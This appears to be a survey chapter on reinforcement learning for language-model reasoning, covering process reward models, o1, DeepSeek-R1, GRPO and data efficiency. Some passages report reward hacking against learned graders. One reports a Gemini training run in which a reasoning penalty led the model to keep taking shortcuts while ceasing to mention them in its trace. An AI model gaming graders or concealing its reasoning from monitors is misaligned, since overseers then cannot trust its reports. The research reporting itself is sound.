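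Later work suggests that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own output. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on solutions to competition maths problems. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B scored 17 and 19 percent on the test after training on human-written solutions, and both scored 23 percent after training on solutions written by a larger model. Even training on model-written solutions with wrong final answers could give better results than training on the human-written ones, probably because many of the steps were sound. Rewording the human solutions with a language model also improved results.

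This makes occasional faulty reasoning in the training data look less harmful, but correct answers still matter. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, models trained on solutions with right answers scored 34 to 38 percent, compared with 16 to 21 percent for those trained on solutions with wrong answers. The models in these experiments had at most 9 billion parameters, and the solutions came from a stronger model. STaR doesn't use a stronger model, so faulty reasoning can build up from one round to the next.

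### Steps or outcomes

If right answers can hide wrong reasoning, an obvious remedy is to judge the reasoning itself. In April 2022, the research organisation Ought argued for this approach well beyond maths. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts two ways to build an adviser for business decisions. An outcome-based system learns from returns or other long-term results, and comes to favour actions that look good in hindsight. A process-based system imitates actions that a human supervisor judges good in advance, after evaluating them thoroughly with AI tools.

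Ought gave two reasons to prefer supervising the process. Some tasks, such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions, have no outcome that a developer can use for training. And a powerful system trained on a measure of success may find ways to score well without doing what people want. The idea was not new. *Thoughts on process based supervision* recounts that the writer Holden Karnofsky credited it mainly to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

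Uesato and colleagues published the first detailed comparison of the two approaches in 2022, using maths problems from GSM8K. They measured two kinds of error. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The trace error rate is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step, which matters when people rely on the reasoning, for example when a student uses it to learn a method. The two approaches had similar final-answer error rates, but process supervision needed less data and had a lower trace error rate.

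Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in 2023 with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from a collection called MATH. Human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral (correct but making no progress), and stopped at the first negative one. Before joining the main part of the project, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75 percent of 30 test questions.

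The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team collected nearly 1.1 million labels but dropped those used for quality control and those from unfinished tasks. The labellers worked mostly on wrong solutions that the team's best grader so far had rated highly, because these showed where the grader was mistaken. In a smaller experiment, selecting solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

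The team used the labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities. A solution with ten steps at 0.95 each scores about 0.60, but if one of those steps falls to 0.1, the score drops to about 0.06. For comparison, the team also trained an outcome reward model, which is much like Cobbe's verifiers and learns only from whether the final answer was right.

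GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each grader chose one per problem. The PRM's choice was correct for 78.2 percent of the problems and the outcome model's for 72.4 percent. Taking the most common answer gave 69.6 percent. The ranking was the same on more than 200 questions from recent science and maths exams that were too new to be in the pretraining data. On those, the PRM scored 72.9 percent, the outcome model 63.8 percent and the most common answer 61.3 percent.

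The two graders had learned from different solutions, so the team ran a fairer test in which smaller graders all learned from the same solutions, with the large PRM replacing human labellers. Graders trained on step labels did best at every dataset size. Those trained on the large PRM's verdict on a whole solution did noticeably better than those trained on a check of the final answer, because the PRM could detect many solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

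Lightman and colleagues suggest that their result and the earlier tie are compatible. In their experiments, a small amount of process supervision worked about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), a public summary of the work, adds the safety argument that rewarding steps trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse, whereas outcome rewards may reinforce bad reasoning. OpenAI had not tested this argument, because it used the step labels only to train the grader and deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. The experiments showed that a PRM is good at choosing among finished solutions, but they did not show what happens when a model trains against one.

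### Step labels without people

Human step labels were also too expensive to collect on a much larger scale. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) notes that labeling PRM800K required subject experts, and looks for a way to do without them.

The basic method, which Math-Shepherd and a similar project called MiPS used, is to cut a solution off after a given step and have a model finish it many times. *MM-PRM* (2025), which applies step grading to maths problems with images, explains that the step's label is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer. Suppose again that the answer is 12. If 14 of 16 continuations starting after the second line reach 12, but only 3 of 16 starting after the third do, the third line probably contains a mistake. Later versions use tree search, which treats partial solutions as branches of a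 tree and concentrates on the promising ones. *MM-PRM* describes this as the most effective approach.

People then have to supply only problems and answers, as in STaR. But the labels don't measure quite what a human labeller would. The model may correct an earlier error in a continuation, which makes the faulty step look better than it is. A correct step towards a difficult solution may look bad because the model cannot finish the solution. The method also replaces human labour with computation. A solution with ten steps needs 160 continuations at 16 per step. Since every label comes from checking final answers, correct answers reached by luck can still distort the labels.

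### Why large-scale training mostly rewarded outcomes

When developers began large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, most rewarded only the outcome. One reason was the cost of labelling each step. DeepSeek's 26,000 maths questions, with 16 attempts each, give 416,000 attempts in a single pass, more than five times the number of labelled solutions in PRM800K. The attempts are also much longer, at thousands of tokens each. Labels also go out of date. Lightman and colleagues labelled solutions in ten rounds and retrained their PRM between rounds to find its latest mistakes, while the model that wrote the solutions stayed the same. In reinforcement learning, that model keeps changing and starts to make different mistakes.

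Checking a final answer takes almost no effort compared with labelling each step. If a large amount of outcome supervision improves a model about as much as a small amount of process supervision, a developer with plenty of compute and few expert labellers will prefer outcome supervision.

The other reason is that a model can learn to exploit a step grader. A PRM is a trained model and makes mistakes. When it chooses among finished solutions, a mistake leads to one wrong choice. In reinforcement learning, the same mistake rewards the model, which learns to write more of the text that the grader overrates. If every acceptable step earns points, the model can also score by writing steps that are true but useless. Models can write such steps even without this incentive. Early in OpenAI's project, labellers often got stuck in long runs of reasonable-sounding steps that made almost no progress.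 DeepSeek listed exploitation of the grader among its reasons for giving up on step rewards.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same criticism of PRMs, that a learned step grader brings back the opacity and the openness to gaming that checkable answers had removed. Models in agent tasks have still found ways to pass a test without doing the work, but comparing an answer with a known number leaves much less room for gaming.

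More recent research on step rewards puts more emphasis on checks that do not depend on a model's judgement. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* has the model solve a task as a series of program operations, each of which declares the types of its input and output. A program can then check every step against these declarations without human labels. This check can catch an operation that returns text where the next one needs a number, but not one that adds up the wrong column. Ryo Kamoi and colleagues (2026) keep a learned step grader but train it with the help of formal verification tools instead of human labels.

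Agents pose a harder problem because it is often unclear whether a single action, such as opening a file, was right. Zhiheng Xi and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate the value of each action from how the attempt turns out, so the reward for a step comes from outcomes, as in Math-Shepherd.

### When a penalty reaches the written reasoning

An accident at Google shows a different risk of training on what a model writes while it reasons. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's reasoning trace. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

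Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Cheng (2026), gives the results of this small run, which was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the total number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of hacking, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

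Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the other run, although the evidence comes from one small run and one comparison.

The penalty differed from the step labels in PRM800K, which marked whether a mathematical step was correct. A model can stop mentioning a shortcut and still take it, but it cannot so easily hide a wrong calculation that its answer depends on. Even so, the result weakens the argument that rewarding approved reasoning makes a model's behaviour safer, because the model may learn to write what the grader approves of while doing something else. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

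## September 2024 to January 2025: o1, DeepSeek-R1 and reinforcement learning on long reasoning traces

By early 2024, models could learn from their own correct solutions, but those solutions were short. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, which writes a long reasoning trace before answering and does far better than earlier models on difficult maths, science and programming problems. OpenAI did not explain how it trained the model. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores to o1, and published a detailed account of its training.

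### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

The main evidence in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) is a pair of charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students. Accuracy rises with the compute used for reinforcement learning in one chart and with the compute used for reasoning when the model answers in the other. Both charts plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so equal gains in accuracy require multiplying the compute.

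o1 solved 74 percent of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general model. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83 percent, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology, o1 scored 77 percent and GPT-4o 51 percent. People who compared answers strongly preferred o1-preview, the version OpenAI released first, for maths, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

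OpenAI said little about o1's training data. It described the training as "highly data-efficient" and said that the constraints on scaling it differ substantially from those on pretraining. It did not disclose the model's size, the problems used in training, or how it scored the model's attempts at them.

OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning traces from users and showed them only a summary written by the model. One reason was that it wanted to be able to monitor the traces for safety problems, such as attempts to manipulate the user. It argued that monitoring works only if developers do not train the model to make its traces comply with company policy, and it did not want to show users traces from a model without that training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

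Outsiders therefore had to guess how o1 worked. Some expected a search program that explores many partial solutions and picks the best. *o1 a technical primer* argued that there was no such program, and that reinforcement learning had taught the model to search within its own text by trying one approach and switching to another if it failed. DeepSeek soon reached similar scores with this simpler method, although that does not prove that OpenAI used it.

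### Group relative policy optimisation

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Learning from an attempt requires comparing its score with a baseline, the model's usual score on that question. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm at the time, gets this baseline from a second model, usually about as large as the first, which predicts the final score from a partial attempt. The second model takes up a lot of memory and compute. Predicting the score is also difficult for long reasoning traces, because the first model may later correct what it has written.

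GRPO does without the second model. For each question, the model makes a group of attempts, and the average score of the group serves as the baseline. If attempt i has the score rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the scores in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

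Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and gets it right four times, scoring 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The 16 advantages add up to zero.

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
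|---|---|---|
| 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none wrong |

A single success on a hard problem thus has a large effect, as does a single failure on an easy one. The model learns nothing from a problem that it always or never solves, because every score then equals the mean. The standard deviation is also zero, which would make the formula 0/0, so developers add a small constant to the denominator, as *AgentMath* (2025) does, to make every advantage 0.

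The full GRPO objective adds two safeguards:

J = average over the group of [ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ) ] − β·D

Here ρᵢ is the probability of attempt i under the current model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The two probabilities differ because DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and then used them for 16 successive updates. The clip function limits how much a batch of attempts can change the model. With ε = 0.2, for example, a successful attempt has no further influence once it has become 1.2 times as probable as before. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for this. DeepSeek used a small penalty for R1 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. Some later projects, including *AgentMath*, leave the penalty out.

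GRPO's main advantages over PPO are that it needs fewer computing resources and is easier to use, but it does not necessarily give better results. When DeepSeek compared the two on competition maths problems, PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning.

The GRPO algorithm alone also cannot explain R1's results. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH problems from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. That training used about 144,000 questions, with 64 attempts at each. Attempts were limited to 1,024 tokens, and a learned reward model scored them. For R1, DeepSeek started with a far larger model, checked the answers directly, and at first allowed up to 32,768 tokens per attempt.

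### R1-Zero: training without example traces

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning alone to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would restrict what the model tried. In the prompt, DeepSeek asked the model only to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.

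DeepSeek gave equal weight to the accuracy and format rewards. For code, accuracy meant passing a set of tests. DeepSeek did not use any learned reward models for these subjects, because it had found that models learn to exploit them.

R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step, or about 5.3 million attempts over the run's 10,400 steps. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and to 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. The gains were largest on hard problems. On the hardest of the five levels in the MATH collection, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 percent, while the model soon solved more than 90 percent of problems in the three easiest levels.

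DeepSeek did not reward length, but R1-Zero's responses grew longer throughout training, presumably because longer attempts were more often correct. Response length and accuracy both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps.

The content of the reasoning changed too. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start of training, though longer responses may account for part of this increase. The word "wait", which often precedes a correction, was almost absent early on and became common only after about 8,000 training steps. In one trace, the model stopped mid-calculation to write that it had reached an "aha moment", then rechecked its steps.

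DeepSeek describes these habits as emerging from reinforcement learning without anyone teaching them. But *DeepSeek-R1* also says that some web pages in the pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero might have picked up some of its reasoning style from another model. To test this, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. After this training, the model scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for its ordinary instruction-following version. It cannot have learned from o1's reasoning, but it had seen other written-out solutions during pretraining.

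Reinforcement learning needed a capable starting model. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful gains on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved. Qwen2-Math-7B also improved, so a smaller model may be enough if it is specialised in maths.

### From R1-Zero to R1

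R1-Zero was unfit for release because its traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English, and because it did poorly on tasks outside its training. On IFEval, a test of whether a model follows precise instructions, it scored 46.6 percent, compared with 86.1 percent for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base.

To fix this, DeepSeek prepared a "cold-start" set of several thousand examples for supervised fine-tuning. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept the readable ones with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote the others, using these as examples, and people checked the results. Although people guided the process, language models wrote most of the text in the set.

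R1 tends to write "I" in its reasoning, whereas R1-Zero more often wrote "we" or used no first-person pronoun. DeepSeek chose this style largely because users like it. It warns that R1's lifelike reasoning style mainly reflects its engineers' choices and is not evidence of human-like intelligence.

The rest of the training had three stages. DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned model, adding a reward for the share of words in the right language. The added reward kept the traces readable but slightly reduced performance on code in a test with a smaller model. DeepSeek then used the resulting model to write solutions for a much larger fine-tuning set, went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it on that set. A final round of reinforcement learning covered both reasoning and general requests.

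| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on the base model | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on the cold-start set | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | Dev1 plus RL on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | Base model fine-tuned on the larger set | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Dev3 plus RL on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

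AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judging model prefers the tested model's answers to general requests over a reference model's. Most of the work after R1-Zero improved how the model responds to users. On AIME, R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero.

In the last stage, DeepSeek did use learned reward models, because a program cannot check whether an essay or a piece of advice is good. It trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared, and one for safety on 106,000 responses labelled safe or unsafe. Longer training against the helpfulness model led to reward hacking, in which the reward kept rising while the language model's performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps.

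R1's high scores do not seem to come from memorised exam questions. DeepSeek took its maths training problems only from competitions held before 2023, and removed about six million maths texts from the pretraining data because they overlapped with test questions. Removing overlapping texts still misses reworded questions, so a new exam is a better check. On the 2025 AIME, R1 solved 75 percent of the problems, o1 80 percent and DeepSeek-V3 22 percent.

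### Tree search and step rewards

DeepSeek also tried more complicated methods before settling on this one, including rewarding individual steps. Besides the problems described earlier, retraining the step grader took extra compute, and DeepSeek judged that the benefit was too small to justify it.

The other method was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero had used to look ahead in board games. DeepSeek had the model divide its answers into steps and used a value model to estimate which partial solutions were worth continuing. It then trained both models on the solutions the search found and repeated the process.

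Training with tree search worked much less well for language than for board games. A chess position has a limited number of legal moves, while the number of possible continuations of a text grows enormously with its length. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could explore from each point, but it then sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also depended on a value model, which was hard to train well enough to keep improving the system. DeepSeek found that tree search can still help when a finished model answers questions, and says that its failures do not prove that either method is unworkable.

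### What DeepSeek's data consisted of

DeepSeek used one collection of prompts for reinforcement learning and another of finished responses for the larger round of fine-tuning.

| Subject | Prompts for RL | Fine-tuning examples | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 26,000 | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 17,000 | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 22,000 | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 15,000 | 10,395 | 2,739 |
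| General | 66,000 | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Total | 146,000 | 804,745 | 5,355 |

The prompt counts are approximate. The reasoning subjects have either 80,000 or 88,000 prompts, depending on whether the code data includes 8,000 bug-fixing problems in addition to its 17,000 competition questions. Neither total matches DeepSeek's statement that R1-Zero's training made 1.6 passes through its questions, which would require about 208,000 questions at 32 per step over 10,400 steps.

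The prompts contain very little text by any of these counts. The maths, science and logic questions average 122, 161 and about 420 tokens respectively, and total about 13 million tokens. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts averaged 5,000 tokens, the model wrote about 27 billion tokens during training. The larger fine-tuning set contains about 4.3 billion tokens, more than 90 percent of them in maths and code.

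People no longer had to write solutions for the reasoning subjects, as they had for GSM8K in 2021. DeepSeek considers human solutions a poor guide for long reasoning because people usually leave out the steps where they check and reconsider their work.

Most of the questions already existed. The maths problems came from exams and competitions, and the bug-fixing problems from reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. Some of the logic puzzles were synthetic.

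Making the checkers took more work, because programming competitions publish their problems but often keep their test cases private. For 7,655 such problems from two competition sites, DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek then used contestants' submitted solutions to select the tests, discarding any that a correct solution failed and choosing from the rest those that exposed errors in wrong solutions. This still required human work, which the contestants had already done for other reasons.

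The need for a checker also determined what the model could practise. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because it could not easily tell whether they were correct. The science questions were all multiple choice, with four to eight options, so a model that guessed at random would earn the reward 12.5 to 25 percent of the time. For subjects such as writing and factual questions, DeepSeek reused parts of DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data and added reasoning, which human annotators checked.

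This training was inexpensive. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that training R1-Zero and R1 and creating the fine-tuning data took 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This does not include the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base. Most of these details come from a revised version of the report. *Nature* published the work in September 2025 as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Researchers also began studying that year how few problems are enough for this kind of training.

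### Passing reasoning on to smaller models

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta on the same set of about 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Training one model on the outputs of another is a form of distillation. The smallest of the six has 1.5 billion parameters and scored 28.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, three times GPT-4o's score in the same comparison. The versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters scored 55.5 and 72.6 percent.

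DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0 percent on AIME. The distilled version scored 72.6 percent and also did better on science and code tests. For a model of this size, imitating a stronger model's reasoning worked much better than learning from its own attempts. DeepSeek adds that going beyond human ability may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, rather than distillation alone.

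Reasoning traces are therefore valuable data. Producing them takes a strong model and a lot of trial and error, but anyone who has them can use them to train another model by ordinary fine-tuning. This helps explain OpenAI's mention of competitive advantage, since competitors could have collected o1's raw traces as training data if OpenAI had shown them.

### Independent confirmation from Kimi k1.5

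In the same month as DeepSeek, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported results close to those of o1 and R1. Its model scored 77.5 percent on AIME and 96.2 percent on a set of 500 MATH problems, and did better than 94 percent of human competitors on the programming site Codeforces. In *Kimi k1.5*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) attribute these results mainly to letting the model write longer reasoning traces. The traces came to include planning, reflection and corrections, and the team did not need tree search, a value model or a process reward model.

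Kimi k1.5 was trained on images as well as text, so the method was not specific to DeepSeek's model or data. Long traces also helped train a version of Kimi k1.5 to give shorter answers, and that version still scored 60.8 percent on AIME, far above GPT-4o's score.

Moonshot linked the method to the shortage of text, writing in its report that the amount of available data limits pretraining, but that with reinforcement learning, models "can scale their training data by learning to explore with rewards". Models can generate more tokens to train on this way, but developers still need new and harder problems as their models improve.

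### Solved problems as data for the next model

In January 2025, the pseudonymous writer gwern argued in an influential early comment that much of the point of a model like o1 is "to generate training data for the next model" rather than to serve users (quoted in Willison, 2025). Every problem that o1 solves could become a training example for its successor, o3. If o1 reaches the right answer after a long attempt with many dead ends, a developer can remove the dead ends and train the next model on the clean solution. That model would then find the answer more directly and could spend its reasoning on harder problems.

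The comment was a reply to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, which discussed how o1 and o3 improve with more compute per answer. OpenAI had recently reported that o3 solved 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of problems that can each take expert mathematicians hours. According to gwern, a developer can run long reasoning once and keep part of the benefit in the next model's parameters, instead of repeating the reasoning for every answer.

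STaR had already trained a model on its own correct solutions in 2022, but the problems were now harder and each solution contained more reasoning. Gwern was also making an inference about OpenAI from outside the company. The clearest evidence came a few days later from DeepSeek, which had produced its larger fine-tuning set in much this way. An intermediate model, Dev2, wrote several solutions to each reasoning problem, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It then trained a new copy of the base model on these and about 200,000 examples of other kinds.

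The new model, Dev3, scored 78.1 percent on AIME, compared with 74.0 percent for the model that had written the solutions. So fine-tuning passed the reasoning ability on to a fresh model, and the smaller distilled models gained even more. But Dev3's improvement in maths was small, and the extra data may have contributed to it. One round of recycling therefore mostly preserved progress and let the next round of reinforcement learning start from a higher level.

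DeepSeek's approach also differed from gwern's proposal in that it did not try to remove every dead end. It filtered out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, but its published examples still contain doubts, checks and changes of direction. A clean solution may teach a model to reach the answer sooner, but it doesn't show how to recover from a mistake.

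## 2025: how much data reinforcement learning on reasoning needs

DeepSeek trained R1 on tens of thousands of problems with known answers. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers found that a much smaller set, sometimes only a few dozen problems, can give a small model most of the maths gains of a larger set. Long training runs need more problems, because a model stops learning from problems once it solves them every time.

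### From 800,000 examples to one

In early 2025, two projects tested how few reasoning traces a model needs for supervised fine-tuning. For s1, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected about 59,000 questions and selected 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on reasoning traces a Google model had written for them. The fine-tuned model solved 50 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, or 57 percent when the researchers made it reason longer by adding "Wait" where it would have stopped. For LIMO, Yixin Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 examples, and their model also solved 57 percent of the same problems.

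DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size had learned from about 800,000 examples and scored 72.6 percent, so about 800 times as many examples added roughly 15 points. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, note that s1 and LIMO left out trivial and unsolvable problems, which they take as a sign that difficulty relative to the model matters more than the number of examples. A thousand traces is also a lot of text, about 6 million tokens if each is as long as R1's average maths example (about 6,000 tokens), and a stronger model had to learn to write them first.

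Yiping Wang and colleagues (2025) went further with reinforcement learning, training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem that the model attempted over and over. Its score on 500 MATH problems rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. But the researchers had chosen the problem carefully. In *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that such methods require first training on a large dataset to find the most useful examples, so they don't really reduce the data needed.

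Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on 8, 16, 128, 256 or all 1,209 problems. The sets of 16 or more led to nearly the same final accuracy on two maths tests, while the set of 8 led to lower accuracy. They also offer a proof that the number of training updates needed to shrink the gap to the best possible performance from ε to ε′ grows only with ln(ε/ε′). Each halving of the gap would then take about the same number of updates. However, the proof assumes that every update uses a problem drawn from the full range, so it does not cover training that repeats the same 16, and the evidence for small sets comes from the experiment.

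These results come from a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters, which Alibaba had specialised in maths. The main experiments in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* used a Llama model instead, because Alibaba had pretrained its Qwen models on data that improves their maths, which makes it harder to tell what they learn during reinforcement learning. A few problems may be enough because the Qwen model already has most of the ability, but researchers still dispute this.

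### Where more problems helped

Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Less*, tested small training sets of tasks that a program can generate in any number, with correct answers. Some tasks involve counting the integers in a range that meet certain conditions, and others involve working out where objects on a grid end up after a series of moves. The researchers rated each task's difficulty by how many of ten existing models solved it, then trained Qwen3-4B either on easy tasks only or on an equal mixture of easy, medium and hard ones.

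| Training tasks | Counting, easy | Counting, mixed | Spatial, easy | Spatial, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 31.3% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| 100 | 21.9% | 44.2% | 49.9% | 56.6% |
| 200 | 40.0% | 43.4% | 56.7% | 54.3% |
| 500 | 44.2% | 35.5% | 53.1% | 55.7% |

On counting, training on 100 mixed tasks worked as well as training on 500 easy ones. With only 100 easy tasks, training became unstable and left the model worse than before it was trained. Larger sets did not always help, partly because Bauer and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed, so the model practised each task less often. The model trained on 500 mixed counting tasks was still improving when training stopped. The researchers ran each setting once and tested these models on 200 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

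On a third kind of task, about graphs, training raised the score from 29.4 percent to at most 36.5 percent. The model often used up its 2,048 tokens before giving an answer the grader could read, a problem that more tasks would not have solved.

More prompts brought a clearer benefit in open-ended conversation. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on conversation prompts drawn at random from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. These prompts have no single right answer, so a learned reward model scored the responses.

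| Chat prompts | MATH problems | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 76.4% | 83.5% | 34.8% |
| 3,000 | 78.6% | 80.5% | 46.4% |
| 5,000 | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Most of the gains in maths and programming came with the first 1,000 prompts, although none of the prompts had a reference answer. The conversation score kept rising with more prompts. Every run made 15 passes through its prompts, so larger sets also meant more training, with 60 steps for 5,000 prompts and 15 for 1,000. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefits of more prompts and more training. It also relied on data beyond the 5,000 prompts, because the reward model was trained on a large collection of human preferences.

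Yin and colleagues also compared their models with General-Reasoner-4B, whose developers had used about 230,000 questions from many subjects. Compared with training on 5,000 maths problems, using 46 times as many questions brought modest gains, and only on some tests. General-Reasoner scored higher on AIME (16.1 against 14.3 percent) and on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (50.0 against 43.4 percent), but lower on MATH (77.0 against 79.8 percent) and nearly the same on programming.

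### ScaleRL: 100,000 GPU-hours on 53,000 problems

These runs were too short to show how far a model improves if training continues on the same problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments at Meta. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on reasoning traces for a total of 32 billion tokens, or about four passes through the data. For reinforcement learning, they used 53,000 maths problems. They held out 1,000 of these and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps.

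The success rate on these 1,000 problems followed an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before reinforcement learning, and C is the compute used so far. A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In the largest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, the team fitted the curve to the first half and correctly predicted the second. The curve had a ceiling of 0.645, a C_mid of about 10,900 GPU-hours and a B of 1.70. By this curve, the model had made half of its possible gain at C_mid, 93 percent after 50,000 GPU-hours, and 98 percent after 100,000. Doubling the compute again would have brought the total to about 99 percent.

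A power law, the usual curve for pretraining, would have been badly misleading here. When Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first half of the run, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem.

The ceiling depended on how the team trained the model and on the model itself:

| Run | Ceiling A | Compute for half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, usual settings | 0.610 | 2,542 GPU-hours |
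| Same model, attempts of up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 GPU-hours |
| Same model, more attempts per step | 0.645 | 10,909 GPU-hours |
| Llama 4 Scout, 17 billion active parameters | 0.710 | 4,242 GPU-hours |

Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling, A. Changes that raise the ceiling can slow early progress, so a developer who compares methods only in short runs may choose the wrong one. One of the purely technical changes, calculating the final token probabilities with greater numerical precision, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the method.

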